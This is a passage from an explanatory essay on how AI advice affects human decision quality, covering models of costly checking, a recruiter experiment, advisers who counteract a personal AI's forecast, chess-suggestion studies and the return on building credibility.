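If there are only two possibilities, such as sick and healthy, advice can't lower gross utility. Chen and colleagues prove this for any actions and payoffs, as long as the effort of checking equals the reduction in some measure of uncertainty. With two possibilities, advice can only move one probability up or down, so it can't settle one question and remove the reason to investigate another, as the alert did in the treatment example.

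The result generalises earlier work in *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) on choices between two actions with entropy costs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person in that model keeps checking until they reach a fixed level of confidence, say 90%. They act at once if the advice makes them more than 90% sure, and otherwise check until they are 90% sure, so they are right at least 90% of the time.

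Advice can reduce total errors and still make one kind of error more common. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a doctor working alone tests each patient until 90% sure whether they have it. The doctor is wrong about 10% of patients, missing the disease in 7.5% and wrongly diagnosing it in 2.5%. If an AI first correctly rules out the disease in half of all patients, 60% of the rest have it. The doctor tests the rest to the same standard and is wrong about 10% of them, or 5% of all patients. Total errors halve, but wrong diagnoses of the disease rise from 2.5% to 3.1% of all patients because the doctor diagnoses it more often.

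The person may also do more checking with advice than without it. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 8% is already more than 90% sure the patient is healthy and won't test, but an alert that raises the estimate to 40% makes testing worthwhile. *Human and Machine* finds that advice increases effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

The guarantee for two possibilities depends on being able to buy checking in small amounts. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either follow the AI or pay a fixed price to learn the truth about a candidate. Suppose this price is a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter will then pay it whenever they are less than 90% sure. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the two kinds of checking give the following accuracy:

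| Accuracy of AI alone | Person checks until 90% sure | Person can buy a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 85% | 90% | 100% |
| 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, making the AI more accurate first lowers the person's accuracy, then raises it again. Dell'Acqua proves that this U-shape also occurs when the AI gives graded signals instead of a yes or no. If even a full check sometimes gives the wrong answer, the curve is J-shaped, because a perfect AI then leads to better decisions than checking alone. Which model fits better depends on whether the person can check a little more or less, as a recruiter can with a CV, or must check fully or not at all, as with a biopsy.

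### Attention shifts to a routine category

Advice can also make decisions worse even when the person still checks. Chen and colleagues describe someone sorting cases into three serious categories and one routine category. Correctly identifying a serious case is worth 30, a routine one 5, and a mistake 0. Each serious category has a probability of 12.7%, and the routine one 62%. Checking takes so much effort that the person does little of it.

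Without advice, the person never chooses "routine", although it is the most likely category. They use their limited checking to choose among the three serious categories, which gives a gross utility of 4.594.

The AI can send one of two messages. The first, sent in 80% of cases, raises the probability of "routine" to 70% and lowers each of the other categories to 10%. The second lowers "routine" to 30% and raises each of the others to 23.3%. After the first message, the person chooses "routine" about 85% of the time and puts less effort into telling the serious categories apart. Gross utility falls to 4.567.

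Advice does harm in a different way here, though the loss is only about 0.6%. If the person had kept choosing only among the serious categories, gross utility would have stayed at 4.594. Considering "routine" after the first message lowers quality in those cases by 0.033 but saves 0.230 in checking, so a rational person makes the change.

With entropy costs, this dilution of attention can't reduce quality if all categories are equally important or if there are at most three categories. These guarantees apply when each category has its own correct answer. They don't cover the treatment example, because the same treatment is right for two different conditions.

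### Why more informative or clearer advice can lower quality

One kind of advice is more informative than another if randomly scrambling the first could produce the second. Chen and colleagues show that whenever a harmful signal exists, advice can be made steadily more informative so that the quality of decisions first falls and then rises.

In the treatment example, gross utility is 0.364 when the AI gives no information. Suppose the AI uses an alert system that flags severe illness in a growing share of cases and gives no information in the others. Gross utility then falls in a straight line to 0.300. If an exact diagnosis then replaces the alert system in a growing share of cases, gross utility rises in a straight line to 0.600, the highest level possible. It passes 0.364 when the AI gives an exact diagnosis in about 21% of cases.

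If the doctor consulted the same alert system in a growing share of cases, decision quality would fall steadily, as it does in the first half of this curve. The curve then rises only because the advice itself changes. In another of the paper's examples, where one action is a safe default, gross utility is 5.36 without AI, 4.42 with coarse advice and 5.72 with full information.

Advice can improve without causing this dip. If the AI had given exact diagnoses from the start, and had done so in a growing share of cases, quality would have risen throughout, from 0.364 to 0.600. An AI with only two messages could also do much better by flagging the patients whom treatment would harm. The doctor would treat everyone else, and gross utility would be 0.600 without any testing. The choice of what to flag can therefore matter as much as how reliable the flag is.

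Making advice easier to understand can also lower the quality of decisions. If interpreting the AI's output takes more effort per unit of uncertainty than testing does, a rational doctor ignores it, tests as before and achieves 0.364. If interpreting it takes no effort, the doctor reads it, stops testing and achieves 0.300. Between these extremes, a doctor may take in only part of the advice and still test less, and so get less information from both.

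This result describes a possibility, and it applies only if the advice is harmful when fully understood. Clearer information about advice can also help, as the traffic-light ratings did in the earlier trial with physicians.

### Did better AI make recruiters careless?

To test whether better AI leads people to put in less effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The recruiters decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people from an international survey of adult skills, so the applicants' test scores showed which decisions were right. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

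Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got recommendations from one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. They knew how accurate their system was and could practise with it before the main task. In the table, the figures for recruiters with AI combine the no-AI average with the estimated effect of each system.

| AI system | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
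|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The paper's main finding is that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the better one. The evidence comes mainly from the score out of 10, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence (p ≈ 0.05). The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5).

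Neither group did worse than recruiters without AI, although popular accounts sometimes suggest otherwise. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI conflicts with the experiment's results, in which recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, a difference that may be due to chance.

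"Falling asleep at the wheel" is also a doubtful description of what happened. A recruiter who had stopped paying attention and copied the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with that system were right about 74% of the time, so overruling it lowered their accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points on balance. They needed to follow this AI more often, or at least choose more carefully when to overrule it.

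The time measurements don't show better AI replacing recruiters' effort either. Recruiters with the better system spent about as long on each application as those without AI, while those with the weaker system spent about 50% longer. The weaker AI may have made recruiters more vigilant, or they may have needed longer to decide whether to believe it. Even recruiters with the near-perfect system took almost as long as those without AI, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which people check only when they expect it to improve their decision. The number of sections that recruiters opened in each application, a more direct measure of checking, did not differ clearly between the groups.

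Evidence from other settings on whether AI advice reduces human effort is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky to show that AI predictions can crowd out human effort. But people in that experiment classified more statements correctly with the AI's predictions than without them, so any loss from reduced effort was smaller than the benefit of the advice. In the trial of GPT-4 for patient-management decisions, physicians with AI spent about two minutes longer on each case. Radiologists in the blood-clot study rejected fewer of the AI's alerts over time, but not necessarily because they checked less.

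Time spent and alerts rejected are only rough measures of checking. A better test of the theory would record every search or follow-up test, and compare how checking and accuracy change as the advice becomes more informative. It would also need a task with more than two possibilities, or one in which people can't check a little at a time, because the theory predicts that advice won't lower quality on simpler tasks.

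### Who gains and who loses when checking stops

If the person who decides also bears the consequences, losing a little decision quality to save a lot of effort isn't much of a harm. Someone who lets an AI choose a hotel instead of reading the reviews may get a slightly worse room but save an evening of searching. Net utility is the natural measure in such cases, and it is close to the standard that Wolczynski and colleagues propose for AI advisers.

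In medicine, the harms and benefits often fall on different people. In the treatment example, patients lose 0.064 on average while the doctor saves 0.244 in testing effort, even though the model's doctor gives full weight to patients' health. A doctor who cared less about it would test even less. The saved effort could go to other patients, and if it is worth at least 26% as much to them as to the doctor (0.064 / 0.244), patients as a whole benefit. But the patients who missed a mildly beneficial treatment are still worse off, and they may never find out that they missed it.

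Testing can also burden patients with pain, radiation or a long wait for results. To that extent, net utility is a better guide to their interests than gross utility. But the saved effort shouldn't count for much if the doctor skipped the tests only to save time and the hospital would gladly have paid for them.

A hospital might not notice the problem if it reviewed only the patients its doctors had treated, because all of them would have been severely ill and would have benefited. The patients who should have been treated but weren't would be among those nobody tested. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of patients' files as well as final decisions. The model leaves out anything doctors would have learned from the missing tests, so even these records would understate the loss if those lessons would have helped later patients.

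## Why can occasional use of AI be worse than never or always using it?

Occasional use of an AI can lead to worse decisions than never or always using it when someone else is also giving advice and doesn't know whether the person will ask the AI. That adviser can ignore an AI the person never consults and correct for one the person always consults, but has to compromise when the person only sometimes consults it. Liu and Sinchaisri derive this result from a model of a focal adviser, meaning a professional, institution or company system whose recommendation competes with a personal AI's. Occasional help can also do harm without a second adviser, if a person follows the AI at one step and then has to continue alone. Experiments support parts of both explanations, but none has measured decisions across the whole range of adoption.

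### One recommendation for two situations

Suppose the shop manager from the earlier example expects to sell 80 coats. An analyst at head office has studied the orders and wants the manager to settle on 90. The manager may also consult a personal AI, which will forecast 120. The analyst has to send one figure without knowing whether the manager will consult the AI.

Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the manager combines forecasts by the precision-weighted average described at the start. Let μ₀ be the manager's prior estimate, S_A the analyst's recommendation and S_P the personal AI's. Let a be the perceived precision of the analyst's figure divided by the precision of the manager's prior belief, and let b be the same ratio for the AI. The manager's decision is then

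without the AI: D₀ = (μ₀ + aS_A) / (1 + a)

with the AI: D₁ = (μ₀ + aS_A + bS_P) / (1 + a + b)

Relative trust, t, is b / (1 + a). If the manager considers the analyst's figure as precise as their own and the AI's figure twice as precise, then a = 1, b = 2 and t = 1.

The analyst knows the manager's prior estimate, the weights and the probability p that the manager will consult the AI. The analyst also knows what the AI will answer, because anyone can put the same question to it. A rival human expert's opinion would usually be harder to find out. The analyst's loss is the average squared distance between the manager's decision and the target, r:

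L = (1 − p)(D₀ − r)² + p(D₁ − r)²

If the manager never asks the AI, the analyst should recommend 100, because the average of 80 and 100 is 90. If the manager always asks, the analyst should recommend 40, because (80 + 40 + 2 × 120) / 4 is also 90. Adding one coat to the recommendation moves the decision by half a coat without the AI and by a quarter of a coat with it, so the loss is

L = (1 − p)(S_A − 100)² / 4 + p(S_A − 40)² / 16

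The best compromise is a weighted average of 100 and 40, with weights proportional to (1 − p)/4 and p/16.

| Adoption (p) | Recommendation | Decision without AI | Decision with AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | – | 0 |
| 1/3 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 103.3 | 67 |
| 2/3 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 | 94.6 | 62 |
| 1 | 40 | – | 90 | 0 |

The loss rises and then falls as adoption grows because the analyst adjusts to the AI. If the analyst always recommended 100, the loss would be 225p, which rises in a straight line and is highest when everyone uses the AI. Adjusting reduces the loss at every level of adoption above zero, but removes it completely only when the analyst is certain that the manager will ask the AI.

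For any values of the inputs, the best recommendation has three parts:

S_A* = r + (r − μ₀)/a + Δ(r − S_P)

The analyst starts from the target, corrects for the manager's prior estimate, and then moves away from the AI's answer. Liu and Sinchaisri call this last part counteraction. Its intensity is

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

At an adoption rate of 2/3, we start with 90, add 10 because the manager's prior is too low, and subtract 20 because the AI's forecast is too high, which gives the 80 in the table.

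### Where the loss peaks

Substituting the best recommendation into the loss gives

L* = p(1 − p)t²(r − S_P)² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

With t = 1 and a disagreement of 30, this becomes 900p(1 − p) / (4 − 3p), which gives the losses in the table. The manager's prior estimate doesn't appear in the formula because the analyst corrects for it completely.

When adoption rises slightly, some decisions that were made without the AI are now made with it. At low adoption, the analyst sends a figure close to 100, which suits managers who don't ask the AI. Those who do ask miss by more, so further adoption raises the loss. At high adoption, managers who don't ask miss by more, so further adoption lowers the loss. The loss peaks when the two misses are equal. In the example, this happens at an adoption rate of 2/3, when the decision is 10 coats too low without the AI and 10 too high with it.

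The general formula for the peak is

p* = 1 − 1/(t + 2)

The peak always occurs when more than half of people use the AI, and it moves towards full adoption as relative trust grows. This is because the analyst's figure has more influence on people who don't consult the AI, so the best compromise favours them until AI users are a clear majority. At the peak, the typical miss is t/(t + 2) times the disagreement between the target and the AI. In the example, the disagreement is 30 coats, so the typical miss is 10 coats.

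If p is the share of managers who use AI, rather than how often one manager uses it, the loss is also unevenly shared. At 90% adoption, managers who never consult an AI under-order by about 21 coats, while those who do over-order by about 5. The managers without AI decide the same way as before, but their results are worse because the analyst now writes mainly for people who use AI.

### More trust first strengthens the response, then weakens it

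Counteraction always increases with adoption, because the analyst is more likely to be writing for someone who has seen the AI's answer. As trust in the AI increases, counteraction first rises and then falls. In the table, adoption stays at 2/3 and the disagreement stays at 30 coats, while only the manager's trust in the AI increases.

| Relative trust (t) | Shift away from the AI's answer | Loss |
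|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.73 | 22 | 190 |
| 5 | 16 | 395 |
| 20 | 5 | 542 |

When trust in the AI is low, the analyst has little influence to offset. As trust grows, the analyst has more reason to push back, but the same adjustment has less effect on managers who have consulted the AI. Its effect on those who haven't stays the same. Eventually the adjustment would mostly mislead managers who don't consult the AI, so the analyst stops trying to offset its influence on those who do. Counteraction is strongest at t = 1/√(1 − p), which is 1.73 here.

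The loss keeps growing after counteraction starts to fall. When trust is very high, managers who ask the AI adopt its answer, and the loss approaches p(r − S_P)², or 600 in this example. An observer who saw an adviser disagree less strongly with AI might think the two were coming to agree, when the adviser had only lost influence.

The model also allows impossible recommendations. With t = 20, an analyst certain that the manager would consult the AI would have to recommend −1,100 coats to bring the decision back to 90. Since a real recommendation can't be below zero, the analyst in this example can fully cancel the AI's influence only if t is about 1.67 or lower. At higher values of t, the loss at full adoption is not zero.

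Relative trust may rise because people think a personal AI understands their circumstances. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model to a manager who believes that the AI's answer covers everything relevant, while the adviser's covers only part. If the part the adviser can't see accounts for half of the manager's initial uncertainty, relative trust rises from 1 to 1.67. The peak loss then rises from 100 to 186 and occurs at 73% adoption instead of 67%.

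The loss is proportional to the squared disagreement, so if the analyst's target is the true figure, halving the AI's error cuts the loss to a quarter at every level of adoption. In this model, the loss rises steadily with relative trust and falls steadily as the AI gets closer to the target, but it first rises and then falls as adoption increases.

### The adviser's loss can be the person's gain

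Liu and Sinchaisri measure loss against the adviser's target, which may not be the correct answer. For example, an honest analyst may have misread the orders, or a financial adviser may want a client to invest more than is good for them. In such cases, whether adoption helps or hurts the person depends on whose answer is better.

Suppose the shop will sell 120 coats, as the AI forecasts. If the manager never asks the AI, the decision is 90 and the squared error is 900. If the manager always asks, the analyst recommends 40, and the decision and squared error are the same. At an adoption rate of 2/3, the manager decides on 80 without the AI and 100 with it, and the average squared error is 800. Occasional use now gives the best results, because the analyst can't fully cancel good advice without knowing whether the manager has received it.

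The same formulas give a general rule. Let θ be the true figure and let k be its position between the target and the AI's answer, so that k is 0 if the target is right, 1 if the AI is right and one-half if the truth lies midway. The person's average squared error is

(θ − r)² + (1 − 2k)L*

If the target is closer to the truth than the AI's answer is, the person's error, like the adviser's loss, is highest when the person uses the AI only some of the time. If the AI's answer is closer, the error is lowest with occasional use. If the truth is exactly midway between the target and the AI's answer, how often the person uses the AI makes no difference to the average error.

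The case for avoiding intermediate adoption therefore depends on the adviser knowing better than the AI. That may be true of a specialist who has examined a patient when the AI has only a short description of the symptoms. It is less likely to be true where the AI is more accurate, as GPT-5 was in the kidney trial. In that setting, patients could benefit from doctors losing influence, even if the hospital worried about it.

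The model also assumes that people take every recommendation at face value. If an analyst who believes the right figure is 90 reports 40, the manager would probably ask why. If the manager discovered that the analyst had exaggerated to offset the AI, the analyst's credibility would fall, relative trust in the AI would rise, and later losses would be larger. Many professionals also have a duty to say what they really think, so they can't offset the AI this way, however often their clients consult it.

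Liu and Sinchaisri model these limits with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the adviser's usual recommendation and the one sent, so the adviser makes only part of the ideal adjustment. If the adviser usually recommends 100 but the ideal recommendation when everyone uses the AI is 40, going halfway means recommending 70. The decision is then 97.5, and its squared error is about 56 instead of zero.

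If the loss includes the cost of adjusting, and the usual recommendation is the one that suits people without AI, the loss still peaks before full adoption as long as an adviser facing full adoption would make more than 1/(t + 2) of the ideal adjustment. In the example, that threshold is a third. An adviser who would adjust less does worst when everyone consults the AI. Such an adviser may prefer to invest in credibility, although wider use of AI can either raise or lower the return on doing so.

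### When the AI's answer is hard to predict

An analyst can ask the same assistant as the manager and still get a different answer. The manager may phrase the question differently, use another model or mention a local festival the analyst has never heard of. The analyst can then only predict the answer the manager received, based on the available information, H.

Let m be the predictable disagreement, which is the target minus the AI's expected answer. Let V be Var(S_P|H), the variance of the answer around that expectation. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the analyst should respond to the expected answer as if it were certain, and that the smallest possible loss becomes

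L* = p(1 − p)t²m² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] + p × t²V / (1 + t)²

The first term is the same hump-shaped curve as before, with predictable disagreement in place of actual disagreement. The second term rises linearly with adoption and comes from variation that the analyst can't foresee and therefore can't offset. At p = 1, the first term is zero but the second is t²V / (1 + t)², so the loss is positive even when everyone consults the AI.

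Whether the total loss still peaks before full adoption depends on its slope at p = 1. There, the hump is falling at a rate of t²m² and the line is rising at a rate of t²V / (1 + t)². The total is falling only if t²m² is larger than t²V / (1 + t)², and cancelling t² leaves

m² > V / (1 + t)²

If this condition holds, the total loss rises at first, peaks at partial adoption, and then falls. Otherwise, it rises all the way to full adoption. There can be only one peak because the slope of the loss always decreases.

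With t = 1 and a predictable disagreement of 30 coats, the peak remains unless the AI's answer is very unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 60 or more. But if the predictable disagreement is only 5 coats, a standard deviation of 10 is enough to remove the peak. With a standard deviation of 15, the hump would add less than 3 to the loss at its highest point, while the line would reach 56.

Occasional use is most likely to be worse than never or always using AI on questions where an AI gives nearly everyone the same answer and the adviser strongly disagrees with it. For example, a tax adviser might recognise a common mistake that an assistant makes about a local rule and know which way it will push clients. If the AI's errors are small on average but vary from client to client, wider use keeps making the adviser's task harder.

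### Advisers who know who has asked

An adviser who knows whether a person has consulted the AI can avoid the problem. The analyst in the example could send 100 to managers who haven't consulted it and 40 to those who have, and both groups would order 90. If the AI were fully predictable, there would be no loss at any level of adoption. A doctor or lawyer can often find out by asking the patient or client. Once that person has described the AI's answer, the adviser can also discuss its mistakes openly, which may work better than exaggerating in the other direction.

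Even partial knowledge helps, and people's habits can provide it. Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, the City Manager Game, had two rounds that required a four-character code. Of the 69 participants, 57 saw the personal AI's forecast in both of these rounds or in neither, and only 12 saw it exactly once. If everyone had been equally likely to see it in each round, about 34 would have seen it exactly once.

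Knowing these habits would help an adviser. If the 12 people who saw one forecast were split evenly between the two rounds, someone who consulted the AI in the first round had about an 83% chance of doing so in the second, compared with 18% for someone who had not. In the coat example, an analyst who knew only the overall rate would have a loss of about 91, while one who also knew what each manager did last time could reduce it to about 61.

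Past behavior is an imperfect guide, though. In the rounds with the longest codes and an eight-second limit, participants tried to get the AI's forecast 58 times and failed 31 times. An adviser who knew they intended to consult the AI would still often have been wrong about whether they saw its forecast. Consultation also varied more over the whole series than in any pair of rounds. Across all ten rounds that required a code, 20 people never saw the forecast, three saw it every time, and the other 46 saw it in only some rounds.

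### What happened when researchers counteracted the AI

The researchers also used the City Manager Game to test counteraction. In some rounds, they set the forecast of the city's own AI, the focal adviser here, as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's forecast, but on the opposite side. If the outcome was 400 and the personal AI recommended 460, the city's AI recommended 340. Participants saw both figures but did not know the city's AI was following this rule.

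Averaging the two recommendations would have given exactly the right answer, but participants didn't do this. The weights that Liu and Sinchaisri estimated from an earlier set of rounds suggest that this was because people kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast and gave the city's AI more weight than the personal AI. Those weights imply a relative trust of 0.39 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.60). At that level, the model predicts that the loss peaks at an adoption rate of about 0.58, where the typical miss is only 16% of the disagreement between the adviser and the AI.

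The fairest comparison of the two policies uses three rounds per participant, two with counteraction and one without, all showing the personal AI's forecast. The average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without. The difference was −5.5, with a 95% interval from −15.4 to 4.5, so counteraction may have helped considerably or done slight harm. It helped 37 of the 69 participants. Adjusting for differences between the forecasting tasks changed the estimate to −7.3, which was still imprecise. Because results varied so much between people, a study would need roughly 450 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.5.

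Most of the remaining error probably came from participants' own first forecasts. If w₀, w_E and w_P are the weights on the first forecast, the city's AI and the personal AI, the final error under this policy is

w₀ × (error of first forecast) + (w_P − w_E) × (error of personal AI)

Liu and Sinchaisri estimate that the first term had an average size of about 21 and the second about 5. The model's best recommendation would also have corrected for each person's first forecast, but the policy in the experiment offset only the personal AI. To make that correction, an adviser would need to know the first forecast, which people in most real settings never write down. Unlike any real adviser, the researchers also knew the true outcome when they constructed the recommendations.

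The experiment does not test whether occasional use of AI is worse than never or always using it. In the rounds that compared the two policies, everyone saw the personal AI's forecast. In the rounds where people could choose whether to see it, the city's AI did not adjust to how often they did so. A direct test would randomly assign people to different probabilities of seeing the AI's forecast, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A human or automated adviser would know the probability and choose one recommendation before learning what each person would see. Researchers could then compare errors across the groups.

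In such a test, differences between people could raise the loss when everyone consults the AI. In the model, the adviser knows exactly how much weight a person gives each source. An adviser who knows only the average weights will offset the AI too much for some people and too little for others.

### Continuing alone after a good suggestion

Occasional help from an AI can also affect the decisions that people later make without it. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe studying this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only told the player that the moment was important (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players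 had no AI.

Players chose better moves when the AI revealed them (an "action signal"). But on the next moves, without further guidance, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals, which don't reveal the move, improved the immediate move by less, but players also played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players more often needed to be told the move.

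Players still did better in games with either kind of signal than in games with none. The later mistakes reduced the benefit of occasional advice but didn't cancel it, so the experiment is evidence that occasional advice has a hidden downside, not that it is worse than no advice. The experiment didn't include games in which the AI supplied every move. A strong chess engine would win nearly all of those against human opponents, but we would learn nothing about the player from those wins.

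Poulidis and colleagues think that telling players the best move disrupts their concentration and reduces their effort. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the signals "without calculating". Alternatively, the best move may lead to a position the player doesn't understand. An engine may choose a sharp attack because it has calculated a precise way to continue, while the player would have chosen something quieter and known what to do next. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same position to players who had reached it by themselves and others who had reached it on the AI's advice. If only the advised players did badly, lost concentration would be the more likely cause.

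Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, start from the problem of difficult positions. They measure the value of a suggested move as the player's expected result if they make it and then continue alone, minus their expected result if they choose their own move. A move that is best for a perfect player can have a negative value.

A simple example shows how this can produce a U-shaped curve. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and suppose that a player's usual move leads to an average score of 0.55. The engine's best move leads to 0.9 if the engine also supplies the next move, but only 0.4 if the player must find it alone. The engine is available for each of the two moves with probability p, the player always follows it, and its help with the second move makes no difference after the usual first move. The average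 score is

0.55(1 − p) + p[0.9p + 0.4(1 − p)] = 0.55 − 0.15p + 0.5p²

The score falls slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54, as p rises to 0.15. It returns to 0.55 at p = 0.3 and reaches 0.9 when the engine supplies both moves. The mathematics resembles the earlier example of a doctor who always had an AI's treatment advice but followed only some of it. In this case, the player always follows the engine's advice, but how often they use the engine varies.

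An AI can avoid the dip by suggesting moves that the player can handle. If a simpler move leads to a score of 0.6 with or without further help, it is the better suggestion unless the chance that the engine will be available for the next move is above 40%. So the engine's top-ranked move becomes better advice as help becomes more frequent.

Narayanan and colleagues looked for such moves in real games by training a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths would continue. In simulations where players received only a few suggestions, the moves it selected led to better results than the engine's best moves at every skill level. The method also did better than the alternatives when the AI could intervene in up to half of all moves. In an experiment with 20 human players and 600 games, its suggestions improved the results of weak and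 intermediate players and did about as well as the engine's for strong players.

When one decision affects the next, the results depend on how AI help is distributed across the decisions as well as how often it is used. In the two-move example, a player with a separate 50% chance of getting the engine's help on each move has an average score of 0.6. A player who gets help with both moves in half of the games and with neither in the other half averages 0.725. Adoption is 0.5 in both cases, but the second player never has to finish a plan that the engine started and the player doesn't understand.

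## When does wider use of AI lower the return to building trust?

Wider use of an AI lowers an adviser's return to building trust if the AI alone would bring people close to the adviser's target, and raises it if the AI would lead them far from that target. Liu and Sinchaisri derive this for an adviser who can't change the recommendation to offset the AI but can invest in giving that recommendation more weight. The company that makes the AI also has to decide whether to invest in earning trust, and in the main model of that choice, the answer depends heavily on how many users check the system. Most of this is theory, and experiments on certificates and labels suggest that credibility is harder to gain than the theory assumes.

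### Paying once for more weight

Many professionals can't skew their advice to offset a personal AI, so Liu and Sinchaisri extend their model to an adviser whose recommendation is fixed at the target. This adviser can make a credibility investment, spending money or effort so that people give the recommendation more weight, for example by obtaining a certificate, adding explanations or securing an endorsement. They treat the investment as a single yes-or-no choice, partly because people may see an adviser as either certified or uncertified.

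Suppose the analyst in the coat example now thinks the shop should order 100 coats and says so, while the manager's own estimate is still 80. As before, a is the perceived precision of the analyst's figure relative to that of the manager's prior belief, and b is the same ratio for the AI. Let b be 2, and suppose a certificate would raise a from 1 to 3. The analyst's loss is the squared distance between the manager's decision and 100, and the return to the certificate is the reduction in that loss.

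| AI's forecast | Decision without certificate | Decision with certificate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager doesn't ask | 90 | 95 | 75 |
| 100 | 95 | 96.7 | 13.9 |
| 70 | 80 | 86.7 | 222 |

When the AI agrees with the analyst, it provides most of the benefit that the certificate would have provided. If it instead forecasts 70, it lowers the decision to 80, which is 20 coats below the target, and the certificate then cuts that error by a third, to 13.3. This cut is worth a lot because the loss grows with the square of the error, so it reduces the loss by more than a cut from 10 coats to 5 would.

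The analyst has to decide whether to buy the certificate before knowing whether the manager will ask the AI. With adoption p, the highest cost worth paying is

c̄ = (1 − p)R₀ + pR₁

where R₀ is the return without the AI and R₁ the return with it. If a′ is the higher level of perceived precision, the two returns are

R₀ = (r − μ₀)² × [1/(1 + a)² − 1/(1 + a′)²]

R₁ = [(r − μ₀) + b(r − S_P)]² × [1/(1 + a + b)² − 1/(1 + a′ + b)²]

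Here r is the target, μ₀ is the manager's prior estimate and S_P is the AI's forecast. The returns R₀ and R₁ don't depend on p, so the threshold is a straight line from R₀ at no adoption to R₁ at full adoption. If the AI forecasts 100, the threshold is 75 − 61p, and an analyst facing a cost of 50 would stop buying the certificate once adoption passed about 41%. If the AI forecasts 70, the threshold is 75 + 147p, and an analyst facing a cost of 100 would start buying it once adoption passed about 17%.

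### Why the line doesn't bend

In the earlier model, the adviser's loss first rose and then fell because the adviser changed the recommendation as adoption rose. Here the recommendation stays at 100, and adoption changes only how often each of two fixed returns applies.

If the analyst could freely adjust the recommendation as well as buy the certificate, the return to credibility would rise and then fall as adoption increased. When the adoption rate p is 0 or 1, the analyst could reach the target by choosing the right figure, so the certificate would add nothing. At an adoption rate of 2/3, with the AI forecasting 70, the certificate would cut relative trust from 1 to 0.5 and reduce the loss from 100 to 35. So professionals who must say what they think may respond differently to the same rise in adoption than advisers who can shade their advice.

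### When the line slopes down

The threshold falls with adoption when R₁ is smaller than R₀. To see when this happens, take the analyst out of the picture and ask what the manager would decide using only the prior estimate and the AI. Call this figure M:

M = (μ₀ + bS_P) / (1 + b)

Wider adoption lowers the return to credibility if

|r − M| < k × |r − μ₀|

where k depends on a, a′ and b and is about 0.77 in the example. The manager's prior is 20 coats from the target, so M has to be within 15.5 coats of it. If the AI forecasts 100, M is 93.3 and the line slopes down. If it forecasts 70, M is 73.3 and the line slopes up.

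The line can slope down even when the AI is wrong. A forecast of 130 is as far from the target as a forecast of 70, but its error offsets the manager's low prior. M is then 113.3, and the return with the AI is only 56. At a forecast of 110, the two errors cancel, and the certificate has no value to the analyst whenever the manager asks the AI. If the AI instead repeats the manager's estimate of 80, the return rises to 125, because the analyst has to counter two low estimates rather than one.

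Liu and Sinchaisri describe the two extreme cases. If the prior is already on target and the AI is not, credibility helps only when people consult the AI, so its value rises with adoption. Its value falls with adoption if the prior and the AI together produce the target, because credibility then helps only when people don't consult the AI.

Greater trust in the AI has a different effect from wider adoption. Suppose the manager always asks an AI that forecasts 70. Raising relative trust, t, from 0 to 1 increases the return to the certificate from 75 to 222. The return peaks at about 239 when t is a little under 2, then falls to 127 by t = 10. As with counteraction, greater trust in the AI at first gives the analyst more to correct, but eventually leaves the analyst with too little influence to correct it. If the AI forecasts 100, more trust in it lowers the return throughout.

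### When the adviser gains and the client loses

In the model, the certificate is valuable to the adviser if it moves the decision towards the adviser's target, which may not be the truth. Suppose the analyst earns a bonus for large orders and wants the manager to buy 100 coats, but the shop will sell only 70, as the AI forecasts. The analyst's return from the certificate is the same as before, 75 without the AI and 222 with it. The certificate increases the manager's squared error by 225 without the AI and by 178 with it. The AI reduces the harm to the manager but roughly triples the analyst's return, so in this case wider use of an accurate AI strengthens the incentive to build trust in bad advice.

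Even an honest adviser can gain too much credibility. In this model, a certificate makes the adviser seem more precise without changing the advice. Suppose the manager and the analyst are equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 100. If the manager weights them equally, the average squared error is 50. If a certificate persuades the manager to put three-quarters of the weight on the analyst, the error rises to 62.5. The certificate would help only if the manager had been underrating the analyst.

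An analyst who considers only their own return can also invest too little. If the analyst pays for the certificate and the shop keeps most of the benefit, the analyst may refuse an investment that would be worthwhile for the two of them together.

### Can an adviser buy credibility?

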